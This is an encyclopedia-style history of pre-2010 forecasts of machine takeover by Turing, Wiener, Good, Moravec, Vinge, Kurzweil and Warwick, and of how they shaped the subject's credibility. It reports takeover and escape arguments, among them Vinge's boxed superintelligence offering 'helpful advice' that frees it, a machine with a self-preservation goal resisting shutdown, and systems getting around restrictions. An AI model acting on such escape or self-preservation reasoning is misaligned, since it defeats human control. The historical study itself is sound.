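# Dramatic academic warnings about AI before 2010 and their effect on the subject's credibility

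## Machine takeover as an academic subject before 1988

Between 1988 and 2009, a handful of academics and inventors told the public that machines would soon outstrip, rule or replace humanity. The best known were Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist; the inventor Ray Kurzweil; Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England; and Hugo de Garis, who worked on building artificial brains. Vinge and Kurzweil popularized the "singularity", a supposed point after which machine-driven change runs too fast for humans to foresee or follow. During this period, the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) might endanger humanity had a poor reputation among the people who built AI systems.

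Before 1988, eminent mathematicians had already written and broadcast about losing control of machines. AI as a whole had also lost a good deal of credibility, mostly over forecasts that promised benefits. This history complicates the idea that dramatic predictions made machine takeover harder to take seriously in computer science departments.

Stigma here means the professional harm that comes from being linked with a topic, whatever the quality of one's work on it. For example, a doctoral student with a sound argument about machine takeover drops the subject because the department would laugh. The term does not cover ordinary criticism, such as a referee rejecting a paper on the subject because its argument fails. An abandoned thesis leaves few traces, so the evidence for stigma comes largely from recollections and from remarks about what colleagues would think.

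A dramatic prediction is a public forecast of takeover, extinction or transformation that its author states with more certainty or detail than the argument supports. Possible signs are a date, "will" where the evidence allows only "might", vivid detail about events nobody could foresee, and a first audience of newspaper readers instead of colleagues who could check the reasoning. None of these is conclusive, because a date with an honest error range can be more modest than a vague prophecy, and a scientist can reason carefully on the radio. Calling a prediction dramatic is therefore a judgement that needs to be justified in each case.

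In 1950 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the theoretical basis of computing, admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views on thinking machines (quoted in Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, 2023). He also set a fair standard for conjecture, which he said does no harm as long as readers can tell it from proved fact.

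### Turing and Wiener on losing control

A year later, Turing (1951) discussed machine takeover in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester in which a guest's talk led into a panel discussion. The regular panellists included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Turing supposed that machines which could learn would soon outstrip human powers, and concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, included the passage in a timeline of early arguments about AI risk.

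*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of Turing's warnings from 1951, that even if people might keep the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, humans as a species should "feel greatly humbled". The claim of takeover therefore had a public audience from the start, though Turing gave no date and qualified his claim with "seems probable".

Norbert Wiener, a mathematics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He made a much fuller case in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a *Science* article based on a lecture to scientists in Chicago. Wiener disputed the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put in. His counterexample was a program that played checkers. It scored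 each possible move by weighing factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, then reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours, such programs could beat the people who had written them.

Wiener thought a machine could be dangerous through speed alone, even if it was no cleverer than people. If a machine acts faster than its operators can follow, they may understand what it did only after it has finished, when criticism is useless. He compared this to a car that hits a wall before its driver has reacted. An off switch does not solve the problem, because the operator has to know when to use it. Wiener likened this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because the patient can no longer sense the body's position.

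Wiener then turned to the machine's goal. A factory programmed for maximum output of bottles could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before anyone thought to stop it. He cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A machine trained on war games to decide when to launch missiles could win on points at the cost of the country's survival if the scoring rules did not match what the country wanted. When people cannot intervene in time, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He saw the same underlying contradiction in slavery, where an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, although complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together.

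It is hard to call Wiener's article a dramatic prediction, although some of its language is strong. He wrote of national survival, and said that the machine dominance the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had predicted was coming "nearer and nearer". But he supported each alarming claim with a mechanism that readers can inspect, and he conceded that the brain would remain better at some level of reasoning for a long time. When friends told him that machines would play master chess in 10 to 25 years, he declined to endorse the figure, saying he was no chess expert.

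### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, supplied the argument that most later forecasts of machine takeover drew on. Good (1966) gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965.

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
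2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Its successors could do the same in turn, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

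The first three steps follow almost from the definition, so the argument depends mainly on the fourth. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" occur, but his short argument omits a premise it needs, that each gain in design ability leads to enough further gain to keep the process going. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the designers' ability, progress levels off.

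Under the proviso in the fifth step, humans are to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, but a machine that would give an honest and useful answer is already, to some degree, under control. Readers often meet the argument without this proviso. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, a web collection on organism.earth, ends the sentence at the words "need ever make". That version keeps Good's promise but omits the unsolved problem on which it depends.

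Good wanted the machine built and did not preach doom. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early, and most of the fifty or so pages concern how brains and machines might store meaning. The abstract describes a theory of groups of brain cells, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb, and Good's guess that the first such machine would use "vast artificial neural circuitry". In a 1959 report he had already outlined the intelligence explosion and said that it might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He wrote of the machines, "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human ...".

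Good gave several dates, which Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant between 1972 and 1989. That guess assumed it would happen within a century, which he thought "odds on". In 1962 he gave the date as 1978 and the cost as about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In the 1965 paper he thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he moved to 1994, plus or minus ten years.

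Good is a borderline case of dramatic prediction. He wrote of extinction, gave dates and used the word "unquestionably", but he also published his error ranges and revised his figures over the years. His dates were wrong. Burden and colleagues describe nearly all thinking about human-level AI before 2000 as extremely speculative, but they credit it with a profound influence on the people who later tried to make it rigorous.

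### The promises AI did not keep

The forecasts that hurt the field in these decades came from its leaders and were mostly optimistic. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, said in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music of real aesthetic value. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

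The second of these forecasts has a worse reputation than it deserves. As Muehlhauser points out, Simon immediately added that people would keep a comparative advantage in operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service, so he expected them to go on working alongside the machines. The chess forecast can't be defended in the same way, because no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997.

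Marvin Minsky of MIT, another founder, was hopeful but more guarded in 1961, when he said that machines "may" surpass humans in general intelligence within his lifetime. By 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Minsky said he never made the most lurid forecast attributed to him. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach published "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person" in *Life* magazine, about a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, one that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. According to the quotation, the machine would reach genius level within months of that, and its powers would be "incalculable" soon afterwards.

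Minsky denied saying the words in a long written rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser gives good grounds for believing him. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Turing "Ronald". He claimed that the robot could roam the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who spent much time with Darrach, said that the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because it was changing computers throughout his visit. Minsky's later account of his own views also deserves some caution. He recalled believing that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record of him endorsing that range dates from 1981.

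A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field gives a better idea of opinion among working researchers. Of these, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. Roughly three in four did not share the optimism for which the period is famous. From outside the field, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had ridiculed it since his 1965 report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". Muehlhauser read the report expecting to side with Dreyfus's detractors, but concluded that the criticisms were largely correct and that AI researchers had hardly answered them.

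Governments then cut funding for the field. In 1966 an American committee reported that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect, and the US government stopped funding translation projects after spending about $20 million. In Britain the Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. In 1973 he reported that no part of the field had delivered the major impact its researchers had promised. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast with the size of the problem that methods that work on toy examples stall on real ones. Donald Michie and John McCarthy, two leading AI researchers, argued against him in a BBC television debate, and McCarthy later wrote that AI researchers had known about the problem from the beginning.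 According to the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the British government nonetheless ended its support for AI research in all but two universities.

American military funding also shrank around 1974. Moravec, who would become one of the boldest forecasters himself, later blamed his colleagues' proposals. He said they had promised the Pentagon's research agency too much and, feeling unable to promise less the next time, had promised more. Patrick Winston of MIT gave much the same account to *Fortune* in 1982, describing researchers who had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when money was scarce.

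Historians call such a period, when funding and esteem for AI research fall because researchers have not kept their promises, an AI winter. The severity of the first one is open to dispute. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson remembered 1975 to 1985 as boom years. The large laboratories lost contracts, but interest in AI kept growing. Membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, was 1,241 in 1973 and had nearly tripled by 1978.

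The whole field of AI had a doubtful reputation, at least according to one of its own researchers. In 1976, twelve years before the first of the predictions this history covers, Drew McDermott wrote that AI had "always been on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery".

Excitement about AI returned in the early 1980s as businesses took up expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task. One of them, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. *Machinery of the Mind*, a book about AI in those years, describes a trade exhibition where one firm's brochure read "We've built a better brain" and the salesmen sounded like carnival barkers, while McCarthy sat amid the noise with his head in his hands. At a 1984 panel, McDermott warned that inflated expectations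 could end in disaster. He and the other senior researchers there brought the phrase "AI winter" into use while business was still booming. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and many firms abandoned their expert systems in the 1990s.

AI's bad reputation outlasted the slump. In October 2005, just after five robot vehicles had finished a 132-mile course in the Nevada desert, the New York Times article *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* (2005) still described AI as a field that "for decades has overpromised and underdelivered".

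Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect in the medium term, and that the sales talk of the 1980s was mostly about narrow products. A search for individual published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992, though it may have missed some because the people who ran it belonged to a small circle with its own reading habits. All three forecasts extended the trend in computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. One came from the AI scientist David Waltz and two from Moravec.

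## Dated forecasts of superhuman machines, 1988 to 2006

Moravec began comparing computers with brains because of his work at Stanford in the 1970s on the Stanford Cart, a camera on a wheeled platform. According to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克* (2026), an account of a recent interview with him, the cart stood still for 10 to 15 minutes while its computer processed the view, then rolled forward a metre and stopped again. The computer ran at about 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second). Moravec thought existing computers were about a million times too slow for human-level intelligence. His supervisor, John McCarthy, thought they were fast enough and that the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

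Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, traced how his predicted dates for human equivalence moved. In 1974 he believed that an Apollo-scale effort could close the gap in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. His article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, from later in the decade, still suggested human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". By the end of the 1970s he could see that nobody would pay for an Apollo programme in AI, and he revised his estimate to about 20 years, provided people tried as hard as the nuclear weapons laboratories did. By the mid-1980s even that looked unlikely, and he decided to make the case "more rigorously and more dispassionately" in a book.

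### Moravec's robot children

In *Mind Children* (Harvard University Press, 1988), Hans Moravec put the brain at 10 trillion operations per second and extended the falling price of computing until a machine of that power became affordable. People quote different dates from the book. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) gives 2028 as the year when affordable computing power would match the brain's, while *Hans Moravec*, an index page for the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives 2010. Both are close to dates in the book, because Moravec expected enough power in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a personal computer by 2030.

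Moravec expected machines to keep improving past the human level, in a runaway of the kind Good had described, until they outcompeted people and took over the economy. Humans would benefit from the machines' labour for a while and then fade away. Moravec welcomed this. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University's *Superhumanism* records, he called the robots "a continuation of us" and compared their arrival to a new generation of children replacing its parents.

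Some of Moravec's readers were appalled. Penrose (1990), in his *New York Review of Books* review *Matter Over Mind*, twice described Moravec's ideas as "horrific". Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. When he debated Moravec in Germany, Weizenbaum said that Moravec was talking about the genocide of biological humanity. Moravec recalls that his reaction was that no species lasts forever.

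In his second book, *Robot* (1999), Moravec raised his brain estimate tenfold, to 100 trillion operations per second, and expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by about 2030. He also described the whole universe turning into an expanding sphere of pure computation, which he called "mind fire". In a *New York Times* review quoted in an archived encyclopedia entry, *Hans Moravec*, the philosopher Colin McGinn accused him of writing "bizarre, confused, incomprehensible things about consciousness".

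Moravec based his hardware date on price and speed data for 150 computers going back to 1900. That date is an ordinary extrapolation, though its subject is exciting. His forecast of a friendly succession is a dramatic prediction in the sense used here. He supported it with an analogy to family life, which can't show that machines would treat people as children treat their parents.

### Vinge's thirty years

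Vinge had used the word "singularity" for this kind of transition in *Omni* magazine in 1983, as the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity* notes. His main statement came ten years later, at a symposium that a NASA research centre sponsored in March 1993. The abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) began: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence ..." A slightly changed version in the *Whole Earth Review* brought the argument to general readers that winter.

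The body of the paper is more careful than its abstract. The critic and novelist Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become intelligent by themselves, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might work so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates mainly on hardware's steady growth.

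Vinge also explained how he could be wrong. At a 1992 workshop at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally assumed, in which case the brain might be ten billion times more powerful than the computers of 1992. If so, he wrote, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s and the singularity might never come.

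Moravec regarded superhuman machines as humanity's heirs, but Vinge saw them as a danger that nobody could remove. He listed the physical extinction of humanity among the possible outcomes and thought there might be worse ones, such as superhuman minds using human-like minds as components. He argued that laws would not help, because every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage, so a country that banned it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He thought confining the machine would also fail, and compared it to holding people under house arrest with captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also set them free. Vinge also doubted that rules could be built into the machine, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less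 able than its unrestricted competitors, which people would prefer.

These arguments start where Good's account of the intelligence explosion ended, with a machine that is supposed to explain how to keep it under control. Vinge did not prove that control is impossible, because his captives already want to escape and he gave no reason why a machine would. Still, a reader could follow his reasoning and object to a particular step, which would not be possible from the abstract alone. He hoped that combining people with computers, which he called intelligence amplification, might be an easier and less hostile path.

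### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil was already known for practical inventions, including a machine that read printed text aloud to blind people. He wrote for the general public and sold far more books than the other two. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolated exponential trends in many technologies to predict human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. His charts drew heavily on Moravec's. Burden and colleagues also cite his claim that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years' worth of technological progress.

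Kurzweil discussed dangers, but he was mostly delighted by the prospect of superhuman machines. He expected people to merge with their machines and so outlive their bodies. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes his hope that an AI will one day recreate his dead father from DNA and the memories of people who knew him. Kurzweil says the result might be "more like my father than my father would be, were he to live".

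Kurzweil named a single year for the singularity, decades ahead, and so claimed much more precision than Vinge had with his 25-year window. A single year was also easier to remember. For readers new to the subject, Kurzweil's work was an odd introduction to a possible catastrophe, because he presented it as a promise of immortality by a given date.

### Reading a date off the curve

All three men relied on the same calculation. Grace (2015), who studies AI forecasts, lists its inputs: how much hardware it takes to do what a brain does, what hardware costs now, how fast that price is falling, and how much somebody would pay.

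The brain estimate is the hardest of these to make. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) bases its estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job.

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times per second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
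3. Matching the retina therefore takes a million times ten times 100 instructions per second, which is 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS.

Moravec called the step from the retina to the brain "a risky extrapolation" in a later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. In the 1998 paper, he checked his brain estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had computing power equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply one thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But this hardly tests the estimate, because nobody had measured that fraction independently, and one third would also have sounded plausible if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power.

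Critics attacked Moravec's estimate at once. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, replied in the journal that published the paper. He doubted that a thin, highly specialized sheet of cells could represent the brain, and he preferred to count neurons instead of measuring volume. He said this would raise the estimate by a factor of ten or a hundred, but his own figures would lower it, since they made the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina. His other estimate, based on signals between columns of cells in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that volume was the better guide because evolution could as easily build one large neuron as two small ones. He conceded that the retina might be either more or less densely packed with computation than the rest of the brain.

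The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because computing power grows exponentially. If hardware doubles every *D* years, the wait until it reaches the brain's level is

*wait = D × log₂(brain's computing rate ÷ present computing rate)*

Moravec put the computing power available to a single AI program in 1998 at 500 MIPS. Reaching the 100 million MIPS needed to match the brain would take a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, that is 26 years, which gives a date of 2024. If Sandberg was right that the brain needs a hundred times as much, another 6.6 doublings would add ten years and move the date to 2034.

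| Time for computing power to double | Crossing date if the brain needs 100 million MIPS | Crossing date if it needs 10 billion MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 | 2022 |
| 18 months | 2024 | 2034 |
| 24 months | 2033 | 2047 |

The forecast date depends more on the assumed growth rate of computing power than on the estimate of the brain's capacity. On Moravec's own estimate, a doubling time of 24 months instead of 12 delays the date by 17 years. He reported that the doubling time was two years after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s, and he suspected that it would shrink further. He had some grounds for discounting engineers who said that progress was about to stop, because engineers had given similar warnings in the mid-1970s and chip-makers had then made faster progress.

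The most pessimistic participants at Vinge's workshop put the shortfall in computing power at a factor of ten billion, which an 18-month doubling time would close in about 50 years, by 2042. The method is persuasive because a forecaster can be wildly wrong about the brain and still name a date within the lifetime of many readers, as long as the growth continues.

### From equal hardware to equal intelligence

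The calculation predicts when a computer will perform as many operations per second as a brain. Matching a brain's abilities would also require a suitable program, and the calculation doesn't predict when anybody will know which operations that program should perform.

Moravec argued from the history of his field that hardware sets the pace of progress in AI and software follows. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers continued to work with about 1 MIPS because they moved from expensive shared machines to cheap ones of their own. He concluded that AI had not had a real thirty-year trial. Once the power of its computers began to double every year, machines began to read text, recognize speech and drive long distances.

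In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Hanson (1998) found the idea that the power of each researcher's computer sets the pace of AI provocative enough to consider becoming "much more hopeful about AI timescales". But he noted that the successes came from fields such as vision, speech and chess, which many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need so much computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems where a program's knowledge seemed to be the limit, and evidence from chess could not show that they were wrong. Hanson also pointed out an awkward consequence of the idea, which is that a government could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving their computers to the rest.

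Moravec cheerfully agreed that the paper was a popular chapter and said he was "better at making up ideas than fighting for them". He criticized the knowledge-based researchers for capturing only the conscious part of thought, when most human skill is unconscious and needs enormous computing power as well as accumulated knowledge. He then built a small model of Hanson's proposal. In it, 1,000 researchers on ordinary workstations get the hardware for full AI in year 20, while ten researchers, each using a $10 million supercomputer, get it in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then, thereby conceding that AI needs something besides hardware. Hanson asked how many trials it needs and how that number depends on the number of researchers, but the exchange includes no figures for either.

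Vinge raised the same reservation in his own paper. He wrote that devising the software would probably be tricky, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. He did not estimate how long this delay would last, but his 2030 limit depends on it being short.

Drew McDermott, who had warned of an AI winter in 1984, examined Kurzweil's version for the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2006. He argued that Kurzweil had not shown that AI would succeed, because curves for computing power and brain scanning do not establish that anybody will work out how a brain produces intelligence. He did not object in principle to the idea that a machine could think. Kurzweil had already answered in his 2005 book that scanners were improving exponentially too and that engineers would copy the brain's design. A detailed scan would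 help, but a wiring diagram can be complete without explaining what the circuit does. McDermott's objection therefore holds against the claim that success is inevitable, though faster computers may still make it more likely.

McDermott's paper also suggests that a leading AI journal would publish work on superhuman machines in 2006, if only to criticize one of the subject's best-known advocates. Moravec had described a cooler reception in 1998, when he wrote that many long-time AI researchers "scoff" at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and consider a few centuries more believable. Moravec was himself a target of this scoffing, and his account leaves unclear whether these researchers thought less of him as a scientist or simply disagreed about the date.

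### The visionary fringe

In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. But he placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond)" of the "visionary fringe", and he compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take the faithful up to heaven. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, later studied this resemblance at length.

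Burden and colleagues, writing in a volume that Rees co-edited, call his scepticism perfectly reasonable, since the ideas then had neither a formal framework nor observations to support such grand claims. But the comparison with the Rapture is a weak argument by itself. A forecast can resemble a religious hope and still be correct, and the comparison fits Kurzweil, who promised a kind of resurrection, much better than Vinge, who did not. Rees's remark is more useful as evidence of the two men's reputation. He took extinction seriously but still thought they stood outside respectable opinion, and he judged them by their standing as well as by their arguments.

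Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was much harder to dismiss as a fringe figure. In April 2000 he published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*, after being alarmed by a conversation with Kurzweil and an advance copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy largely accepted the hardware forecasts of Kurzweil and Moravec, but his conclusion was closer to Vinge's. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines, unlike nuclear weapons, might copy themselves, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause destruction that had once required a state and its rare materials. He proposed that humanity give up some lines of research altogether.

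John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid answered Joy the same year. They accused him of tunnel vision, saying he had followed the technologies into the future but left out society, which argues, regulates, boycotts and changes course. Genetically modified food had looked unstoppable in Europe a few years earlier, but public opposition had recently stopped its advance. On robots, they argued that people learn to speak and think by living with other people, which machines do not do.

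The point about society is a good argument against anyone who treats a technological trend as inevitable. It is less effective against Joy, who wrote his essay to provoke the kind of public resistance they described. It also does not answer Vinge's argument about competition, because one country's boycott does not bind its rivals. Their point about robots has held up poorly, since language models have learned to converse fluently from text written by social beings.

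Joy, Brown and Duguid, Hanson, and McDermott were all arguing about whether the claims were true. If any of them rejected a claim, that was ordinary criticism, and the forecasts contained plenty to criticize.

### The dates in late 2026

By 2010 almost none of these dates had arrived. The exceptions were Moravec's guesses from the 1970s, which few people remembered, and the supercomputer date in *Mind Children*, which was met. The forecasters' poor reputation in those years therefore can't have come from missed predictions for 2029, 2030 or 2045.

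Supercomputers directly tested the weak step in the forecast, from hardware to intelligence. Several had passed 10 trillion operations per second by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech did it with 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million. By Moravec's 1988 estimate, this was enough hardware for a human mind, but no such mind appeared. Moravec pointed out that nobody in robotics had access to these machines, and that his own company's vehicles ran on about a billion operations per second, roughly the brainpower of a guppy. This is a fair defence of his method, since no one tried to build a mind on the faster machines. But it also means that knowing when the hardware would be ready was not enough to predict when machines would become intelligent.

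Affordable hardware has arrived close to schedule. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, launched in 2022 at $1,599, can do about 80 trillion arithmetic operations per second. Moravec forecast 100 trillion in a $1,000 computer by 2030. The comparison is loose because he counted a different kind of operation.

Interest in Moravec has revived as hardware has improved. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2026) became eager to interview him after writing an essay on the idea that AI improves mainly with scale. Huxiu reports that Gwern had once thought such reasoning seemed like numerology. In July 2026 *New York* magazine published a long profile of Moravec by Dan Kagan-Kans, the first reporter in years to get an interview, according to Understanding AI's *Introducing Dan Kagan-Kans*. According to Infobae, Kagan-Kans found the method crude, the brain estimate doubtful and the growth of computing power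 far less steady than the straight line on the chart, but he called the emphasis on computing power brilliant and thought the prediction had ended up on target. Moravec, now 77, says that things are more or less on track and that it won't take much longer.

Moravec's 1988 forecast was not "on target" about how AI would develop. He thought developers would have to wait for cheap computers, because nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human when millions of inexpensive humans were available. Companies now spend far more than that to train a single model. He also expected designers to build minds out of specialized modules, and he considered neural networks, which learn from data, a dead end. Geoffrey Hinton was developing them down the corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s. Moravec told Kagan-Kans that he was astonished to see Hinton's "silly ideas" pass the Turing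 test overnight.

Other predictions in the 1998 paper have aged well. Moravec expected learning to displace hand-written programs as computers grew faster. He described large computers at a factory training a system once and copying the result into many smaller machines, much as companies train and distribute AI models today. He also pictured human abilities as a landscape slowly flooded by computing power, with theorem proving in the foothills and movement, dexterity and social life on the peaks. That order has held up fairly well for mathematics and robots. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*, a newsletter essay from autumn 2026, notes OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, among the most famous open questions in mathematics. Moravec, meanwhile, only recently bought the first robot vacuum cleaner that does what he expected of one in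 the 1980s. But computers became capable of conversation, which belonged near the peaks, much earlier than the picture implies.

Vinge's "within thirty years" ended in March 2023. Nobody had created a superhuman intelligence of the kind he meant by then, so his most quoted sentence was wrong, or at best early. His more careful range of dates runs until 2030. The newsletter's present-day reasons for taking him seriously include Anthropic's report that its own models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026. That figure is the company's own, and writing code is only part of building a better AI system. Vinge's test was stricter, since it required a greater-than-human intelligence that drives progress faster than people can follow. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is three years away and looks far less eccentric than it did when Rees wrote. His later date of 2045 remains untested.

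Moravec's calm about robots replacing humans once depended on his expectation that people would write every detail of the robots' motives into their programs, and so choose their character. Developers instead train neural networks rather than writing them line by line, and he now concludes from the way these systems get around restrictions that such control won't work very well. He still thinks that humans will have to make way for machines.

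## Kevin Warwick and the protest of the British AI society, 1997 to 2001

Kevin Warwick based his forecast on the position of humans among the animals, rather than on price charts or an estimate of the brain's computing power. The day after his book *March of the Machines* came out, he presented the argument in three steps in *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997), an article in the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, a weekly newspaper for British universities.

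1. Humans dominate the earth because they are more intelligent than other animals, many of which are stronger or faster.
2. Machines are becoming more intelligent and will far exceed humans. They need not be conscious, or think as people do, for this to happen.
3. Machines will therefore dominate humans, who must be ready for "a life of slavery", perhaps on human farms or as pets.

The first step is only partly true, and Warwick himself supplied a counterexample. He imagined the birth of a superhuman with 1,000 times the normal brain power, and wrote that other people could probably fit it with concrete boots and slip it into the Thames at night. He meant that such a threat would be manageable, but his example also implies that intelligence alone does not bring dominance.

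He therefore had to explain why people could not do the same to a machine, and his answer is the best part of the article. He argued that intelligent networks with no physical reach could take over only things like banking and trade, and that the danger begins when armies connect them to weapons. A defence system that fires without human approval might fire first, particularly if the enemy has a similar system, and a country that switched its own system off would be very vulnerable. Nobody could switch off the internet either, because it is too big and people depend on it too much. Wiener had already worried about machines that outpace their operators, and Vinge about rivals who dare not hold back. Warwick explained how people might lose control of machines they need, but not why the machines would want slaves.

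Blay Whitby and Kane Oliver (2000) pressed this point in a paper on how to avoid a robot takeover. They thought a takeover was possible, but neither inevitable nor probable. They granted that Warwick had stressed how hard it is to define intelligence or to compare it between humans and machines. But they found that he gave no reason for expecting tyranny except superior intelligence, and they did not accept that intelligence is enough to secure power.

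In a review of the book's revised edition for the journal *Kybernetes*, titled *In the Mind of the Machine*, Andrew (1999) did find a motive for the machines. The threat would come from machines that people had given a goal of self-preservation, or that had evolved one. This improves on the newspaper article, since a machine with such a goal might well resist being switched off, but the goal doesn't obviously explain why machines would keep human farms.

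Andrew also noticed that Warwick mostly treated intelligence as the power to dominate, which made the argument nearly circular. That definition makes the third step automatically true, but the second step then needs evidence that machines are gaining the power to dominate, which faster arithmetic or a bigger memory does not provide. Andrew also objected that Warwick had compared a machine, which can expand indefinitely, with an isolated brain, which cannot. In a real conflict, people would have loyal machines on their side against a breakaway group. That comparison makes a takeover look less likely, provided that most of the machines stay loyal.

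### Warwick's dates and his critics' date

In the 1997 article, Warwick gave no year and wrote only that machines would match human intelligence in the "not too distant future". He was more specific in April 1998, when he introduced a brainstorming session at the Institute for Social Inventions in London. According to a summary reposted by Spudboy100 (2002), a pseudonymous contributor to a mailing list, Warwick expected computers to have far more computing power than the brain within 20 years and machines to enslave humans within the lifetime of his listeners' children. The participants then proposed remedies, including a peace treaty that would give the robots the moon.

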